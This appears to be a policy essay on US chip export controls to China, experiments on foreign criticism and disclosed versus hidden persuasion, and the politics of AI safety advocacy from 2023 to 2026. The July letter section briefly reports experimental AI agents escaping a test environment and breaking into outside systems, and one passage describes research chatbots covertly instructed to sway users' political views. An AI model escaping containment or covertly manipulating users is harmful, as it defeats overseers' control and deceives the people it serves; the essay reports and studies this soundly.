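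Chinese companies would gladly have used them. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. A university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s that month despite being on an American blacklist, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026).

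Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them. She did not say why or for how long, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

China's response to the H200 helps to show whether the insult or the information in Lutnick's remark mattered more. The H200 was a much better product than the chip he had called fourth best, and the offer came after a summit between Trump and Xi, so offended pride should have counted for less, but China still rationed it. China preferred domestic chips for inference, as we would expect from a government protecting its own industry, and inference is also where those chips can most easily replace Nvidia's.

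China might still have been acting on what Lutnick revealed, since selling the H200 could create the same dependence. But Chinese officials could also have learned this from Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and had openly argued that sales would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. He needed that argument to persuade Washington to allow the sales. If the administration had said nothing about dependence, it would have had trouble answering the members of Congress who wanted to stop the sales.

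Chinese policy has also been inconsistent about dependence on American technology. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American rules. The orders would cost more than $35 billion at list prices. If the cards arrive, they will tie Chinese developers to Nvidia's software, much as Lutnick described. The orders also make it unlikely that Chinese officials consider all American chips too dangerous to use.

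### Controls that do not need China's consent

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips over the internet. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without importing any chips. The rule requires a licence to supply chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

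BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, did not name China in its announcement, but it said openly that it aimed to stop anyone from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also said the United States wanted to promote "the global adoption of American technology", which is close to Lutnick's aim but much more blandly worded.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and complained that the United States was suppressing Chinese industry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Both ministries objected to what the rule did, including its interference in trade with other countries,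 but it still took effect on November 19.

Announcing the aim of an export control is less risky than announcing the aim of a sale, because China can respond to a sale by refusing to buy. An international agreement to limit AI would resemble a sale in this respect, since it would need China's consent whatever Chinese officials thought of the safety arguments for it. An export control doesn't need that consent, but Chinese buyers can still smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and the Chinese government can retaliate by withholding minerals. Candid statements of American aims could strengthen either response, although Chinese companies have had ample commercial reasons to evade the controls since 2022.

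The United States also needed help from allies, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines that chip factories need. The Dutch and Japanese governments had to consider their companies' sales to China, so they had more reason than Sullivan to choose their words carefully. When the Dutch government announced new restrictions on chipmaking machines in March 2023, its letter to parliament cited national security and did not name China, but China still protested.

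## What experiments show about stated aims, foreign pressure and party cues

China protested against the Dutch restrictions on chipmaking machines even though the Dutch government had not named China. Nobody can rerun the announcement with China's name in it to see whether the protest would have been stronger, but researchers can test the effect of wording on members of the public. They write several versions of a message, show each version to a randomly assigned group and compare the groups' answers. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between them almost certainly comes from the wording.

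### American reactions to foreign criticism

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change sets no legal penalties for countries that miss their own targets, so other governments can do little more than criticise. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, studied how Americans would react to such criticism. In their first experiment, in September and October 2018, 2,884 adults read about a future in which the United States joined the agreement and promised to cut its emissions by 25 percent. Depending on the version they read, the government then passed no new laws, or passed laws that cut emissions by 5 or 25 percent. Half the participants also read that many countries said the United States "should be ashamed of itself". The table shows the percentage who approved of what the government had done.

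| What the government did | Without criticism | With criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17 | 16 |
| 5 percent cut | 64 | 42 |
| 25 percent cut | 73 | 70 |

Foreign criticism made a clear difference only when the government had kept part of its promise. Without criticism, the government's approval was 9 points higher for making the full 25 percent cut than for making a 5 percent cut. When other countries criticised only the broken promise, the gap was about 30 points. Foreign pressure did not make full compliance any more popular, but widened the gap by reducing approval of the 5 percent cut, which fell by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

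In two further experiments, with about 1,200 people each, the government responded to the criticism. When it apologized, its approval fell by 8 points instead of 22. When it said that foreign countries had no right to meddle and were trying to "hurt or control" the United States, approval fell by 16 points. Opponents of a rule with a stated foreign target are likely to make this accusation, but here it helped the government only a little. The defiant response weakened the effect of the criticism among Republicans and Independents but backfired among Democrats.

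A fourth experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, varied who the critics were. American allies and other countries had about the same effect.

The scenario was imaginary, and the researchers made sure people saw the criticism, which many voters would miss in real life. The critics were also holding the United States to a promise it had made, which voters may find easier to accept than a foreign attempt to impose a new rule.

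### Brazil and the Amazon

*Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming* (Spektor, Mignozzetti and Fasolin, 2022) reports two experiments run in January 2020, each with a representative sample of about 2,000 Brazilians. In the first, participants read that either an ally or an adversary had criticised Brazil for mismanaging fires and deforestation in the Amazon. In the second, the critics were "other countries", and some participants also read that these critics had called the rainforest a common good belonging to all of humanity. Everyone then rated a possible Brazilian response, such as staying silent, expressing regret or rejecting the criticism.

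People with a strong attachment to their nation were more likely to favour rejecting the criticism, but even for them, neither the critic's identity nor the wording made a difference. The result of the second experiment is surprising, because telling Brazilians that the Amazon belongs to everyone directly challenges their sovereignty. In a summary for policymakers, *How citizens’ nationalist sentiments shape responses to foreign climate criticism*, Williamson reports that most strongly nationalist participants still opposed extreme responses such as defying international agreements. Williamson also advises critics to avoid overusing cosmopolitan language, although the second experiment gives no reason to think this would help.

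Every participant read some criticism, so the researchers could compare kinds of criticism but could not tell whether criticism itself made people more defiant. They also could not randomly assign national attachment. The results held after they controlled for education, income, gender, age and religion, but nationalists may differ from other people in ways these controls don't cover.

In real disputes, criticism often comes with a threat. Later in 2020, Joe Biden said in a presidential debate that Brazil would face "significant economic consequences" if it did not stop destroying the forest. President Jair Bolsonaro replied that Brazil's sovereignty was "non-negotiable". He may have been reacting to the criticism, the threat or both. The experiments left out the threat, so they are better evidence about the effect of criticism alone.

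### China and American criticism

The clearest evidence that foreign pressure can backfire comes from China. In an experiment on women's rights, Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, found that reading American criticism made people more likely to think that China respected those rights well enough and less willing to sign petitions for improvements. Criticism from the African Union had no effect.

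The backlash disappeared when participants read that the American pressure was aimed explicitly at the Chinese government and not at the country as a whole. This experiment comes closest, of those described here, to varying a stated foreign target. It suggests that people defend their nation more readily than their rulers, and that a statement about "China" is riskier than one about a particular ministry or company. But the target was a government accused of mistreating its own citizens, and people may feel differently about a foreign rule that could drive away a national company's customers.

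A target government can also decide how many of its citizens hear a foreign statement. Gruffydd-Jones found that the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, reported at least 228 separate instances of foreign pressure over human rights between 1979 and 2011. The state media mostly chose to report pressure from the United States, especially when relations were tense. This pattern suggests that officials expected American criticism to increase support for them, since a government that feared all foreign criticism would have censored these stories.

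In a later study, *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) asked Chinese internet users whether they would choose to read a story about American criticism of China's early response to COVID-19. Less nationalist people were more likely to choose it, and reading it had little effect on them. People who would not have chosen the story became more positive about their government and country after reading it, but hardly more satisfied with how the government had handled the disease.

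In most experiments on foreign criticism, researchers show it to people whether they want to see it or not. If the 2026 result holds elsewhere, those experiments exaggerate the backlash against statements that only interested people come across. An interview in a specialist magazine would then do little harm until a hostile government or newspaper publicized it more widely. Chinese state media did something like this with Jake Sullivan's speech in 2022.

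### Why the results differ

The American and Chinese experiments measured different things. Tingley and Tomz asked whether people approved of how their government had handled a promise, while Gruffydd-Jones asked whether conditions in the country were good enough. Someone can think their government has broken its word without feeling that critics are attacking the nation. It's harder to agree with a rival power that the country mistreats women without feeling that way.

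Rivalry probably matters too, although the evidence is mixed. In China, criticism from the United States backfired, but criticism from the African Union did not. In Brazil and the United States, participants reacted similarly to criticism from allies and from other countries, possibly because the critics were not named. "An adversary" may provoke people less than a particular country they have heard criticised for years.

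People can also look to their political party when deciding whether to believe a foreigner. Gruffydd-Jones cites a study of Turkey by Nikolay Marinov, in which foreign criticism of Turkish democracy lowered people's opinion of their freedoms only if the leaders of their own party agreed with it. China has no comparable opposition parties, so national identity has more influence on how people respond. This may explain why Americans divided partly by party over the Paris Agreement while many Chinese participants rallied to their country.

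All these experiments also used criticism, which is usually harsher than stating a foreign target. Strong condemnation from unnamed countries did not lead most nationalist Brazilians to support extreme defiance, so a remark about making foreign firms adapt their products probably would not either. The Chinese results are a reason to be more careful when the speaker is American and the target is China.

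### Open and hidden persuasion

Foreign criticism is one part of the problem, but advocates also need to know whether people become harder to persuade once they know what the speaker wants.

A recent experiment with AI chatbots suggests, at least at first sight, that being open makes persuasion much more effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who used a chatbot that the researchers had built. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it had an opportunity in conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

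Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if a proposal for monthly payments of $1,500 had been on the ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden argument by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

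But this study did not test disclosure. The consent form told all participants, including those who got the hidden arguments, that they might encounter persuasive information. The "overt" conversation was a sustained argument on one subject, and the paper does not describe the chatbot announcing its aim at the start. Participants in that conversation could still tell what it was doing, and rated it far more likely to be trying to persuade them than did those who had chatted about autumn.

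The hidden group also received much less argument than the open group. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40 percent of the people in the hidden group. When it did, the sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while some of the hidden arguments came weeks before the final survey.

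An earlier test on the same platform suggests that the amount of argument mattered more than the secrecy. Researchers paid participants to discuss social media with either a balanced version of the chatbot or one with hidden instructions to emphasise social media's benefits for mental health. The hidden instructions moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later, so hidden persuasion can work when people spend enough time on the subject.

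The experiment does show that people can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still change their minds. Concealment also had a small drawback. Even though nobody had revealed the chatbot's instructions to them, people in the hidden group were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to call theirs biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### Warnings and labels

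*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) came closer to testing what happens when people know about the aim. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some saw a brief warning that people can prompt such systems to persuade, and that the systems may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's beliefs by 48 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

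The warning reduced persuasion by about half, which is a large effect, but the arguments still persuaded people. Advocates who state their own aims may lose less, because the warning also said that the arguments might be one-sided, which advocates would be unlikely to say about their own case. It was more like exposure by a critic than disclosure by a campaign.

People seem to care less about who, or what, wrote a message than about whether someone is trying to influence them. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. A label saying that an AI or a human expert had written the message did not change how persuasive it was, even though most participants believed the label.

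There is similar evidence on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide, with one answer already selected. The researchers told participants about this default, before or after they filled in the form, and let them revise their choices. The default still influenced what they chose. Disclosure may do little damage when people don't strongly object to where someone is steering them.

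Being open about a campaign's aims does more harm when the audience strongly disagrees with it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named an issue they cared about and imagined hearing from a campaign on the other side. Some read that the campaign wanted to inform them, and others that it wanted to persuade them. On seven-point scales, those who read that it wanted to persuade them rated the contact as more threatening to their freedom, by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain. They also found it less acceptable, by about half a point, and thought worse of the organisation behind it, by about 0.4 points.

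Participants in this study never received a persuasive message, so the results are about trust in the campaign, not changes of opinion. Nobody read about a campaign that claimed to inform people but turned out to have another aim, so the study also did not compare honest and secretive campaigns, which is the relevant comparison for an advocate who wants to change minds. Willingness to take part fell only slightly, by 0.23 points in Britain and by an amount in the United States that could be chance.

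These studies are also limited as evidence about rules that affect foreigners, because in all of them the people who learned about the aim were also the people someone was trying to influence. A Dutch voter who hears that a rule is meant to constrain Chinese companies is not its target and may like it better for that reason. A Chinese official who hears the same thing is more like the participants in these studies.

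### Climate change and party cues

Voters at home may care less about a rule's aim than about who supports it. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) tried to explain why Republicans had become more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a yearly measure for 1986 to 2014 and a quarterly one for 2001 to 2014, and compared these with news coverage. Statements by leading Democrats, rather than conservative politicians' denials of the science, were the most consistent predictor of scepticism, including among Republicans, according to a passage from the paper quoted by ZME Science (2020).

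The order of events supports the researchers' interpretation. Big Think reports that scepticism among Republican voters rose after Democratic politicians spoke up more for climate science, while changes in opinion did not predict what the politicians said later. The researchers also ran an experiment in which almost 3,000 adults read a statement about the scientific consensus together with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The results again suggested that politicians' cues can make some people more sceptical.

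These findings are the best evidence here that advocacy can turn part of the public against its cause. The polls cannot prove this, because much else changed in American politics over those years, and statements that precede a shift in opinion don't always cause it. The experiment is better evidence of causation, but it measured a reaction to one short message, not to years of news. Democrats were also publicly accepting the science, not disclosing a hidden plan, and some Republicans seem to have taken that acceptance as a reason to doubt the science.

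The influence of political leaders seems to depend on the subject. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that American conservatives doubted climate change largely because of what political leaders said about it. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of these doubts, but it had no influence on their rejection of evolution. People who already have a firm view, perhaps from their church or family, may rely less on politicians. Climate change was newer and more technical, and fewer people had a settled opinion when the parties began to disagree about it.

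### Backlash among the public and among elites

*Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, a 2016 article by Benjamin Bishin and colleagues, used online experiments, real events and large surveys to study how people reacted to advances in marriage equality, which would seem a likely subject for a public backlash. The researchers found no sign that the general public had turned against gay people or their rights, even among groups already inclined to dislike gay people. There was still plenty of organised opposition, as in the Iowa campaign against three judges, but opponents can raise money and get their supporters to vote without changing anyone's mind.

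A mass backlash is a shift in ordinary people's opinion against a policy. In an elite backlash, politicians, donors, companies or campaign groups act against it, often because of interests or beliefs they already had. Either can happen without the other, and advocates who confuse them may respond badly. Softer language might win back some of the public, but it probably won't help much against an industry that has started lobbying against a rule because of what it would cost. In that case, advocates may need allies or a cheaper rule instead.

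An elite backlash can also lead to a public one. Suppose a senator announces that a rule is meant to restrain foreign companies, and voters barely notice. A company's lobbyists show the remark to politicians in the other party, who begin to call the rule a threat to trade. Their supporters hear this and turn against the rule, though they never heard the original remark. The backlash would not appear in a survey taken the day after the announcement, but it might be large in one taken a year later. In the experiments on the nuclear ban treaty, official criticism sharply reduced American support for joining, which shows that the last step, from politicians' criticism to public opposition, is possible.

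The climate study fits part of this account, since party leaders' statements came before the change in opinion. But the gay rights research suggests that not every fight among leaders spreads to voters. Attitudes to marriage may have been too settled for such a fight to change them, or too many people may have had a gay friend or relative.

### Public opinion on AI rules

AI regulation is closer to climate change in the 1990s, since it is technical and fairly new to most voters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants saw pairs of imaginary proposals and chose between them. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied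 at random, the survey could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

A proposal's aim had the largest effect. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed to protect people from harm than one that aimed to promote innovation. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but these differences were about a quarter as large. Even the less popular options had average ratings above the scale's midpoint, so most people did not seem to object to regulation itself.

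People in five of the seven countries favoured international rules over national ones. In China and the United States, which have the most advanced AI industries, they did not. Chinese participants preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. These results count against the hope that public demand will push the US and Chinese governments towards a treaty, although they are weak evidence of how people would react to a particular agreement.

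Support for regulation did not depend on whether people were on the left or the right, which is encouraging for advocates. But most voters had not yet heard clear and opposing signals from party leaders, and the climate research suggests that such signals could split support along party lines.

The researchers also compared "elites", meaning highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, with everyone else. The elites favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other participants did, but favoured government control over company control more strongly. Their answers are only a rough guide to what people with real power over a rule would do, because they were not ministers or chief executives.

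A proposal that applies "at the international level" also differs from one meant to constrain foreigners, because it could bind every country equally, including the participant's own. None of the experiments described here gave people the same rule and varied only whether its sponsors said it targeted foreign governments or companies.

An experiment to test whether stated aims cause backlash would not be hard to design. Participants could read about a bill that requires safety tests for advanced AI models. In one version, its sponsor would say that the tests protect users, and in another, that they will also force foreign developers to change their models. Researchers would separately vary how much the tests cost those developers, to distinguish the effect of the statement from the effect of the rule. They would need to survey people in both the country proposing the bill and the country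 whose companies it would affect, since the same statement could please the first group and annoy the second. They could also vary the sponsor's party. Trade officials and company lobbyists would be harder to recruit than the public, but their answers would be more useful, because they usually decide whether to fight a rule long before most voters have heard of it.

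## AI safety advocacy and its opponents, 2023 to 2026

American companies and investors began fighting AI safety rules when few voters had heard of any. Advocates of these rules have since faced newspaper investigations, subpoenas, hostile advertising and, in September 2026, a public attack by the Trump administration. Some opponents have objected to the advocates' aims, others to their funders or the cost of their proposals.

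The campaigners want to prevent disasters, such as people losing control of advanced AI or using it to make biological weapons. Many have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence to find how money and time can do the most good. EA first became popular through causes such as malaria prevention, but some of its donors have also funded AI safety for years.

### Policy fellows in Washington

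In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding Horizon. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms, such as biased software, and favour licensing rules that suited the biggest AI developers.

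Open Philanthropy had connections to two of those developers. It gave $30 million to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2017, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to the president of Anthropic, a rival company started by former OpenAI employees. Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows which policies to support.

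The critics were attacking funders and aims rather than a particular bill. Much of the investigation consisted of connecting public facts, because Open Philanthropy already listed its grants online. The investigation had no obvious effect on policy. Later that month President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, though officials had been preparing it for months.

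### SB 1047 and its cheaper successor

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have been expensive for companies developing AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, mostly because of these burdens. They argued that it would slow research, drive companies out of California and discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to use. Some opponents also criticized the bill's sponsors. Dan Hendrycks, who ran a safety group that sponsored the bill, had co-founded a company that tested AI models and might have gained customers if the bill passed. He gave up his stake in July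 2024.

The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. He did not mention the sponsors' funding or philosophy.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill. Encode, a nonprofit that began as a student group, had sponsored both bills. The new law kept requirements for safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but dropped the audits and much of the legal liability. The advocates held much the same beliefs as before, so these cuts probably did the most to change the result. Newsom had also commissioned an expert report in the meantime, and the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, which made a state law easier to defend.

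### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which supported the bill. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin said that OpenAI had demanded messages about the bill sent to California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also wanted to know who funded Encode and whether the group had been in contact with Elon Musk.

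Musk was suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded, over its plan to become a for-profit company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of that case. Encode had sided with Musk early on, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were behind its critics. He also said that sheriffs routinely deliver subpoenas and that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53, but had only submitted comments on how it would fit with other standards.

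Calvin called the Musk lawsuit a pretext to intimidate critics and said Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode. Tyler Johnston, founder of another watchdog group, The Midas Project, received a nearly identical subpoena. He said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", though he agreed that Musk was out to get the company.

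Kwon's explanation is reasonable for part of what OpenAI requested from Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring. It is weaker for the request for messages about SB 53, unless OpenAI really suspected that Musk was behind the bill, and weaker still for The Midas Project, which had to produce all its communications with journalists, lawmakers and other advocacy groups. OpenAI mainly wanted information about funders and contacts, much as ExxonMobil had when it petitioned to question the climate lawyers. Small organisations had to pay for the search regardless of what it found.

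### Money on both sides

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million. Its leaders objected to the effects of state regulation, saying that a patchwork of laws would slow American companies and help China. Their first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill as a state legislator. But some of the advertising criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that serves the immigration authorities, perhaps because the committees doubted that voters would punish a candidate for regulating AI.

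Advocates of regulation have rich backers too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The company was already a political target by then. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about being afraid of what AI might become, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that favour you over your competitors.

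### The July letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that more than a thousand experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later, members of Congress introduced two bills, one of which would require a "kill switch" for AI systems.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures at one early count. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not yet ask the government to slow AI development, and they named no foreign target.

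Fortune (2026) accurately described the letter as a request for tools that the government could use if a slowdown ever became necessary. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, simplified the request into a call to slow down now. Some signatories did want that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". But OpenAI itself supported only the narrower request, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

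### September 2026

On September 8 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing on X that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The post had 172 million views within about a week, according to Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

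1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company would give outside inspectors the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

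Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed publicly within nine hours. Mok remarked that the messages "almost seem coordinated".

Trump played down the proposal on Sunday and on Monday told the head of Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax", referring to the fear of AI taking over. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fox News covered Moskovitz's funding in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that by September 17 the administration was running a meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

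A memo by one of Trump's political advisers then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser accused the effective altruism (EA) movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animals, and also brought up veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds. The memo named Amodei as one of the people who built the EA network, though he says he is not a member.

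The quotations from the memo describe effective altruists as people and do not address Amodei's three steps. The movement was easier to attack than the steps were. A 2024 survey cited in Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) found that 70 percent of the movement's members leaned left, about 69 percent were male and 75 percent were white, with an average age of 32. Forlini interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they turned into laws.

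The administration's underlying objection was that slower development would let China catch up and would hurt a stock market that depended heavily on AI companies. AI shares did fall sharply on the Monday after the essay.

The officials responded within days to what company leaders had said, which is unusually clear evidence that advocacy provoked counter-mobilization. But the hostility predated the essay. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The calls for a slowdown turned an existing quarrel with one company into a campaign against a movement. The prospect of a slowdown seems to have provoked the officials, and they would have had the same reason to resist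 if Amodei had not explained how the steps were supposed to work.

### The Stanford Review's evidence

At the end of October, a conservative student newspaper published the critics' most detailed case, Wang's (2026) *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" to use the July letter, the OpenAI incident and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a slowdown.

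Wang starts from the organisers' disclosure that two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, had given the letter "organizational support", and then traces the nonprofits' connections. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's two leaders, has had an account on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. Hedley later worked at a charity that had received $17.9 million from a fund belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder convicted of fraud. Steven Adler, the other leader, gave money in April to a political committee that gets most of its funds from Anthropic through another group. Encode's website lists its supporters.

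Nearly all of this comes from forum profiles, funders' pages, a professional networking site and official donation records, so the individual facts are fairly reliable, but they support a weaker claim than the one in the headline. Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed in 2022, about two years before Hedley joined the charity. Adler's donation came three months before the incident that supposedly set off the campaign. Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks first or second among contributors to the sponsors of the two House bills, but such rankings usually combine donations from a company's employees and its political committee. Coxon had accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which would be odd in a campaign meant to benefit the company.

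Wang also overstates the letter by describing it as a call for the government to slow AI development. The article shows that people with shared beliefs, employers and donors worked on the same cause, but it doesn't show that they planned the events or misled anyone about what they wanted.

### Where the critics have a point

Readers might take a letter from employees, a warning from a nonprofit and a speech by a member of Congress for three independent judgements. If the same donors had supported all three, the agreement among the three should count for less, even if the coordination was honest. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes this complaint about organisations that warn of AI's dangers. The complaint is fair even where the funding is public, because few readers look it up.

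Anthropic's interests also deserve suspicion. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic told investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Limits on the pace of progress might preserve its lead. Karpf also doubts that the industry should regulate itself. However, Amodei's plan would bind Anthropic too, and a warning that sends AI shares down can reduce the amount Anthropic raises from its share sale.

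Critics dislike effective altruism (EA) for nearly opposite reasons. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the movement gave Silicon Valley's rich an excuse for hoarding wealth and power. Williams (2026) wants stronger action against AI and argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to the companies to lead it. Sacks thinks that groups with EA ties are trying to hold the AI industry back. More careful wording about strategy could not satisfy all three.

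The attention has not obviously weakened the movement. Its leaders decided to explain themselves more, and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that "we're on an up right now", citing attendance at an October conference (eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)). However, Robinson has reason to sound optimistic in public, and conference attendance measures enthusiasm among existing supporters.

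### Laws, promises and polls

Three states have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws' main requirements.

| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
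| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

All three laws passed despite the industry's spending, and Illinois passed its law after Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. Industry pressure did change their contents. New York's governor, for example, had the legislature's bill rewritten to resemble California's. The governors had signed all three before the September attacks, so the laws' passage is not evidence about the attacks' effects.

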